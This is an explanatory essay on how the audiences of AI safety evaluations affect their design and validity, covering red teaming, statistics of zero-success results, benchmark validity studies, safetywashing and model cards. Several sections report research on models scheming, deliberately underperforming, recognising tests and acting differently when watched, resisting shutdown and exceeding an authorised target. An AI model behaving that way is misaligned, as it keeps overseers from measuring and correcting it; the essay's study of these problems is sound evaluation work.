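# How the intended audience changes the design and validity of AI safety evaluations

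## Who safety evaluations are for and what makes one valid

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, or whether its safeguards hold. AI developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run others. Tests of what models can do have become almost ubiquitous, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), though their rigour varies greatly. The results reach researchers, regulators, customers and investors, and a test that serves one audience well can mislead another. Most of the material here comes from three practices: red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations, and the model and system cards in which developers publish their results.

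Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. With a chatbot, testers typically write requests that might slip past its safeguards, and the developer then fixes whatever they find. The method is good for finding flaws but poor for comparing models, because two red teams can get different results for the same model. In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that the outcome depends on the testers' expertise, how well they work together and even their mood that day.

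A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make serious harm possible, such as breaking into computers. Evaluators use proxy tasks to avoid causing the harm itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that should reveal whether it has the necessary ability, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. One variant, the uplift study, is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

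A model card, a format that researchers proposed in 2019, is a short document describing a trained model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card is the longer safety report that a developer publishes when it releases a major model. Both can change the testing as well as report it. The model card template called for results broken down by demographic group, so a team had to test for those differences to complete it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) credits the template with making such breakdowns more common across machine learning.

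### What each audience wants

Researchers want to estimate how often a model does something, under which conditions, and how far off the figure could be. They can accept an inconclusive answer. Regulators can't accept one for long, because they must decide whether to act and may later have to explain that choice to a court or a legislature, so they want a decision they can defend. Customers want reassurance that a product will not harm or embarrass them, and few will read a methods section. Investors want disclosure of material risk, meaning risk large enough to affect a decision to buy or sell. A failed safety test matters to them mainly because of the lawsuits, delays and lost sales that may follow.

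But one set of results often has to serve every audience. Weidinger and colleagues note that scores from static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) appear in release decisions, marketing material, procurement guidelines and policy debates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that regulators have begun to treat developers' safety evaluations as their main evidence. Developers also plan for several audiences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. Anthropic's framework scored 90% for sharing results, with summaries for the public and reports to government, staff and the board, but 50% on replication, because nothing in it required third parties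 to repeat the tests.

Some companies seem to publicise one set of safety tests and rely on another for their own decisions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies based consequential decisions on internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than on published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Five interviews can't show how common this is.

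### Eight guarantees

A methodological guarantee is a property of a test that lets a reader rely on its conclusion. Eight such guarantees cover most of what can go right or wrong when one audience uses a result produced for another.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined construct | Testers state exactly which ability or tendency they mean to measure | "Hacking ability" becomes "can break into a patched web server without human help" |
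| Comparison or baseline | The result stands beside what happens without the model, or with an older one | One group of novices uses the model and another uses only a search engine |
| Full elicitation | Testers make a serious effort to get the model's best performance | They give it tools, many attempts and a version without refusal training |
| Stated uncertainty | The report gives the sample size and a margin of error | "0 of 60, upper bound 4.9%" in place of "0%" |
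| Threshold fixed in advance | The developer writes down, before testing, which result will make it act | "Three successes in 60 attempts will delay the release" |
| Reproducibility | A second team could run the same test and get a similar result | The report names the model version, prompts and scoring rule |
| Independence of the tester | Whoever runs or judges the test has no stake in the outcome | An outside laboratory picks the tasks and may publish a bad result |
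| Complete reporting | The report covers every test, including failures, and says what the tests left out | It lists all six tests, not the best four, and notes that every prompt was in English |

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and it depends first on defining the construct. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give an example from hiring. A system accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job, and an employer reads a low forecast as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence. But people also leave because conditions are bad or a better offer comes along, so the forecast can be accurate without measuring diligence. Safety test results can be misread in the same way. Passing a virology exam shows that a model knows virology, but does not by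 itself show that the model could help someone make a pathogen.

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test conditions. No single measure can guarantee it. Real users write in languages the test did not cover, connect the model to other tools and keep trying for months. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and the Singapore Consensus concludes that it has already confounded some evaluations. Complete reporting at least lets readers see how far the test conditions were from their own. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does not represent, because nobody can judge whether an undeclared exclusion matters.

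Regulators already use some of this vocabulary. Mukundan and colleagues cite a provision in the European Union's AI Act on assumptions about what data measure and represent, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. They also cite a voluntary playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that distinguishes construct validity from external validity by name.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and too little of it produces false negatives. How much is enough depends on the danger being tested for. For misuse by criminals, Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify a claim of adequate effort by giving themselves an advantage. Testers can work with a model that has had no safety training and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If testers fail even with these advantages, criminals probably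 will too. Testers have no such advantage when the danger is a model causing harm on its own initiative. They would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, and the model might underperform on purpose.

Kaur goes further and denies that a harm rate is a property of the model. The measured rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers sampled their prompts, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. This supports the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that evaluators should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and report their attack and judging methods with the results.

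All of this matters most for rule-out claims, which are claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or falls below a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act. The argument is that any system able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy task, and this model cannot do the proxy task, so it cannot do the dangerous one. The first premise fails if a system could cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task. The second fails if "cannot" only means that the model did not do the proxy task in the attempts the evaluators made.

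### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a model fails all of 60 independent attempts at a harmful task. Call its chance of success on any one attempt *p*. The chance of 60 straight failures is then (1 − *p*)^60, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The result is thus compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.9%, or 490 successes in 10,000 attempts. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts, gives nearly the same answer, 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits the mathematics to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. A model that succeeds once in every hundred attempts would still get through this test without a single success 55% of the time. At a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who can retry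 freely needs only 14 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

A researcher might report, "We saw no successes in 60 independent attempts with these prompts, tools and scoring rules (95% upper bound 4.9%)." This is about as much as the data support, but it doesn't include a recommendation. Whether a success rate as high as 4.9% is tolerable depends on how bad the harm is and how many people will try, and the researcher has no special authority on either.

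A compliance officer might write: "We tested the model as our safety framework requires, and it did not reach the threshold." This adds a decision to the researcher's sentence, along with a record that the firm followed its procedure, but it omits the number of attempts, the upper bound and any indication of how hard the testers tried. If the threshold were a 1% success rate, the observed rate of zero would be below it, but the firm would need 299 attempts without a success, not 60, to bring the upper bound under 1%.

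A marketer might write, "Our model scored 0% on dangerous tasks." This turns one task into "tasks" and omits the test conditions and the denominator, the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 0% without a denominator or rounding rule does not establish that the count was zero. Two successes in 1,000 attempts also round to 0%.

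This example assumes that the attempts are independent, an assumption real reports seldom justify. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* compared published zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each. In its report on its Gemini model, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can go directly into the formula above. If the 60 attempts were really five tries at each of 12 tasks, and tries at the same task tend to fail together, then for a claim about new tasks the sample is closer to 12 than to 60. With a sample of 12, the upper bound rises to 22%.

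How much a perfect score tells a reader also depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur asks how far such a score should shift the odds between a model having a given harm rate and having half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, 458 prompts with no harmful response shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate, so a public benchmark such as AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is big enough. If the given rate is 0.1%, a perfect score on the same 520 prompts should lower a reader's belief in the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score on 100,000 prompts could not shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that for any catastrophic misuse this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

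Skilled attackers are one alternative to running thousands of benchmark prompts. Kaur calculates that if a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single campaign that fails to break a model provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts of an ordinary benchmark at the 0.1% rate. Those percentages are illustrative, and a red team that cannot state its own rates cannot claim that its failed campaign provides this much evidence.

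### Why outside readers change a measure

Long before anyone tested a chatbot, historians and social scientists were studying what happens when outsiders use experts' numbers. The historian Theodore Porter wrote the standard account, *Trust in Numbers* (1995, new edition 2020), and restated its argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance". He argues that people in a close-knit group can rely on tacit skill and each other's judgment, but strangers cannot, so experts who face distrust from outside fall back on impersonal rules and figures that anyone can check.

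The US Army Corps of Engineers is Porter's main case. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their districts and rarely checked the figures closely. Electric utilities and railways stood to lose business, so they made the Corps explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. Then a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, applied its own method to a dam on the Kings River in California and got a result that contradicted the Corps's. The dispute lasted more than a decade and convinced officials that they needed uniform methods.

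So a suspicious audience can improve a measurement. The railways extracted assumptions that friendly readers had never asked about, which made the reporting more complete and the results more reproducible. Porter's history of accounting shows a drawback. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that bare figures mislead and that professional judgment would serve the public better. Regulators, who were worried about investor confidence, insisted on standard categories and largely won. Investors got comparable accounts but not the accountant's opinion of what the numbers meant, and Porter notes that perfectly legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading.

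In *The Audit Society*, Power describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects the worry that a check can satisfy the demand for checking and still reveal little about what is being checked. But Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, holds that auditing does not inherently subvert what an organisation values and may even enhance it.

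Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers, and an outside evaluator caught them, which is a point in favour of independent testers.

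The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone cheating. The law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Partly because of this finding, the Bank dropped its direct controls on lending. Banks then competed for deposits in new ways, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. In 1975 Goodhart concluded, half as a joke, that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

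Both problems can affect a safety test. A developer that trains its model on questions resembling a benchmark's is teaching to the test, as happened in Texarkana, and CSET warns of this. Goodhart's mechanism is harder to spot. A model's failure at a proxy task may be a fair sign that it is harmless as long as no decision depends on the result. Once a release does depend on it, developers will change how they train their models, and failure at the task may no longer indicate harmlessness, even if everyone involved is honest.

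### Making developers state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They argue that any claim that a model is safe because it did badly on dangerous tasks rests on at least three assumptions: that evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to stop. If an evaluation shows unacceptable danger, or if the justifications are missing or inadequate, the regulator could halt development.

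If the rule applied to the 60 attempts, the compliance officer would have to put back much of what the sentence about the threshold left out. The firm would have to explain why a model that fails this task could not do the harmful thing some other way, and why its testers' best effort matches that of a determined attacker. It would not have to let anyone else run the test. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably still run evaluations that fall short, for the information, but should not offer them as proof of safety.

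Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for systems that might act autonomously. A strict regulator would therefore end up stopping development. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence, and whether it counts against their proposal depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are. A lenient regulator might accept stock phrases as justification, and listing assumptions would then become another of Power's rituals. Much therefore depends on the expert reviewers and what they get to see, since Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold from the public any justification that might alert attackers to a new method.

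## How valid safety benchmarks are in research use

Many safety tests start out as benchmarks that researchers write for other researchers, and the first guarantee, a defined construct, is often already weak before regulators or customers see the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks. Only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The rest had no such stated basis for what they counted as toxic, biased or unsafe.

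External validity was weak too. Of the benchmarks, 143 (68%) test models only on isolated prompts, not conversations. About 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguish minor harms from serious ones. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their exact counts as indicative.

They also describe benchmark scores as proxies of proxies. Researchers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a number, and each step can lose part of the original idea. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

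To get closer to real exposure, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones. But sexual requests made up about 5.9% of a large sample of real chatbot use, and self-harm requests only 0.05%. Multiplying these out gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in 110. (The paper's own table prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.)

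### The same replies under different scorers

A benchmark's results depend heavily on how it scores replies. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five popular harm benchmarks whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. A scorer is a judge model together with its instructions, scale and cut-off. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied every scorer to every prompt set, for 25 combinations, using 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers judged that same reply, so any difference in their scores came from the scoring.

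Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how the unsafe rates of 13 models changed when they swapped a benchmark's scorer or its prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of replies to its prompts unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer labelled about 45% of the same replies unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about 12%. ForbiddenQuestions treats almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Swapping scorers produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in the unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for swapping prompts. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the ranking whatever the method, but one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places.

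They then checked construct validity with a method that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If "privacy" is a real and shared construct, different benchmarks should rank models similarly on privacy. Those rankings should also match each other more closely than one benchmark's privacy rankings match its own rankings on fraud or hate. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

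| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
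| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the top four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. The bottom three fail badly. Scorers disagreed most on borderline responses, such as when a model explained how data breaches expose private information without giving usable steps. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory because they matched categories by their labels, and "privacy" may cover different things in two benchmarks.

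In a larger study with similar results, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. In a subset of benchmarks that used several scoring formats, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. They also found one clear success in over-refusal benchmarks, which were designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests and did measure something distinct from ordinary refusal.

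A scoring rule can also reward a model that shows no judgment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

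The benchmarks also disagreed about which model was safest. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues do not take this as proof that any of them is invalid. But the disagreement means that a developer can't use one score as a measure of agent safety in general.

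### Safetywashing

Some safety scores may mostly reflect how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this argument in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They collected models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reasoning tests, and found the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

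Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had one of 0.81. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks track general capability and the computing power used in training. The other half included tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), on which more capable models did slightly worse. More capable models also did clearly worse on tests of sycophancy, the habit of repeating back a user's opinion, with a correlation of −0.67.

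The choice of metric can decide which half a test falls into. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which adds a term for calibration error to one that shrinks as accuracy rises. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and each always reports exactly that confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, the correlation between accuracy and performance on the Brier score was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a metric using only the calibration term.

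A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. More capable models may actually repeat fewer falsehoods, in which case TruthfulQA correctly records a benefit of capability. Ren and colleagues allow for this case, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that scaling will not fix. They object to treating a bigger model's better truthfulness score as evidence that its developer did any safety work.

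Later tests support the argument in part. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation with capability depended on the metric and the sample of models. On R-Judge, the correlation between general knowledge and the share of harmless records that a model recognised was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across 20. The original correlations, which came from models of 2024 and earlier, are therefore a reason to check each new benchmark but not enough to judge it.

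### Evidence on loss of control

Benchmarks of harmful replies are fairly simple tests. It is harder to test whether humans could lose control of an AI system, a risk that the European Union's code of practice tells developers to assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three authors independently rated each study for each property it covered, 25 ratings in all, and settled differences by majority vote.

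The evidence received one of three marks ("reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient") for each of construct validity, content validity (whether a test covers every important part of the property) and external validity. A single "insufficient" meant the evidence was rated speculative. Otherwise, if most marks were "proceed with caution", the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the finding. If most were "reasonable", it was rated highly plausible or highly implausible. These ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

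| Property | Ratings | Overall judgment | Range from strict to generous marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency (acting and planning alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
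| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
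| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Seven of the 25 ratings were "reasonable" for construct validity, one for content validity and none for external validity. Many of the studies put models in contrived crises or gave them explicit goals, so similar behaviour might not arise in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve strong external validity for the most dangerous properties. Releasing a model on the open internet to test whether it can copy itself, for example, would be irresponsible.

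These ratings also have weaknesses. The studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and the search for them ended in August 2025. The verdict on situational awareness is now the most outdated, at least for the part of it that covers models' ability to recognise a test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness threatens external validity and can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or behave badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

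*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Uuk and colleagues had marked down an earlier study of this kind because models might remember public benchmark questions. That is a fair objection to calling the ability self-knowledge, but a model that recognises a test from memory can still change its behaviour.

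Li and colleagues collect some 2025 measurements of how often models think about being tested without being asked, which is different from being able to spot a test when asked. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

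A model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic analysed the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs that it privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's *System Card* (2026). Unspoken awareness appeared in 6.5% of turns and spoken awareness in 1.1%. Anthropic judged these rates low enough that, together with other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model. Using a later method, Anthropic found unspoken awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations, according to the site Live in the Future. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

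It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' saying they are in a test has little effect on what they do. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour shifted when researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness. Both findings can be true if what a model says about a test is a poor guide to what it has registered. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore little reassurance that models haven't recognised the test.

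*The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo then declined to issue an assessment because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the results would be unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). A researcher can publish that as a finding, but a regulator still has to make a decision without an assessment.

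Customers may see a safety result without its qualification. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared two models on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added in a change log that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

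### Whether research tests ever had the guarantees

Research safety benchmarks largely lack several of the guarantees of rigour that critics accuse compliance and marketing of removing. Their constructs are often vague. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of benchmark papers acknowledge uncertainty, but mostly in disclaimers, and that papers typically report a rate without a margin of error. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. Research benchmarks also mostly rank models, which doesn't require a threshold fixed in advance, so a regulator that demands one is adding a guarantee.

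Reproducibility is the main exception. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of an earlier large study, HELM, for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both studies covered. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks. On the other four it was 0.25, probably because the two teams had prompted the models differently. The agreement is far from perfect, but outsiders could run the comparison and find the likely cause. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could recombine prompts and scorers only because both were public, and Wang and colleagues exposed the flaw in R-Judge by running its official code. Outsiders could not find the same flaws in a confidential test, so it would look better.

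A caveat can also disappear even when the test stays the same. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Ambiguous questions come with a passage that does not contain the answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Unambiguous questions can be answered from the passage, and the BBQ paper presented them as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the unambiguous questions correlated with capability at 0.77, against −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. They also found that Google DeepMind had reported the unambiguous scores as a safety metric. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, although it tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than bias benchmarks.

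## Model cards: from research proposal to release document

The bias scores that companies publish when they release a model usually appear in a model card or a system card. The format began as a research proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues presented at a conference on fairness in computing in January 2019. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. Until then, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers had compared models mainly by their scores on a whole test set, and such scores could hide serious errors. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems already in use failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

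Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. It would have nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might affect how well the model works, such as the people in the data, the camera or the lighting.

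### Results by group and by combination of groups

The template's most demanding rule for the quantitative analyses is that developers should report results for each factor separately and then for combinations, such as age together with sex. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so counting by sex alone or by race alone missed the problem.

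One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The program's four error rates all lay between 4% and 14%, and the card shows 95% confidence intervals for each group. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often for men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program might suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album, but might not suit a diverse group of users. They also warned in the card that the data had no labels for skin type, a known source of errors.

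A hypothetical example shows why combinations of groups matter. Suppose a program labels 1,000 faces as smiling: 100 older men, 300 younger men, 100 older women and 500 younger women. The label is wrong for 14% of the older men and 5% of everyone else. The error rate is 5.9% overall, about 7% for men and 9.5% for older people, so only combining sex and age reveals the 14%. Splitting the data also shrinks the samples. With only 100 older men, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8.5% to 22%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider confidence intervals especially important when a card breaks its results down.

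In their original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues list seven audiences for the model card, including other developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people whom the model affects. They also saw that these readers might want different numbers. A company running a surveillance system wants few false negatives (people the system should have detected but missed), while the people under surveillance want few false positives. The paper proposes that developers report every type of error and explain which ones they prioritised.

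Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of its creator, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. They meant the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The card was a guide to using the model and was not meant to make the case for releasing it.

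### What developers filled in

The largest study of model cards in ordinary use is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, and those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues then searched the cards for keywords to see which parts developers had filled in.

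| Part of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most cards described some of the model's training, but about one in six covered how well it worked or where it failed. Cards that included results tended to give a single figure for a whole test set, the practice the 2019 proposal was meant to end. The gap was also growing, as the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

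Sections on environmental impact were becoming more common too, but 542 of the 639 matched text that automated model-building tools insert. Automation is an easy way to fill in a section, and it works well for something a tool can measure, such as energy use. It would work less well for limitations, which somebody has to think about.

Popular models had fuller cards, so a larger audience may encourage better reporting. It also seems to encourage developers to protect themselves. Among the top 100 cards, about 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for clinical diagnosis, compared with 11.6% across all cards. Liang and colleagues think the disclaimers reflect how easily anyone can download and deploy a model from the site.

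They also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of similar models. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both the newly documented models and the comparison group, though Thanksgiving may have dampened the result. In the second batch, of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Because the batches were small and their results differed, the commercial benefit of a thorough card remains uncertain.

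### From model card to system card

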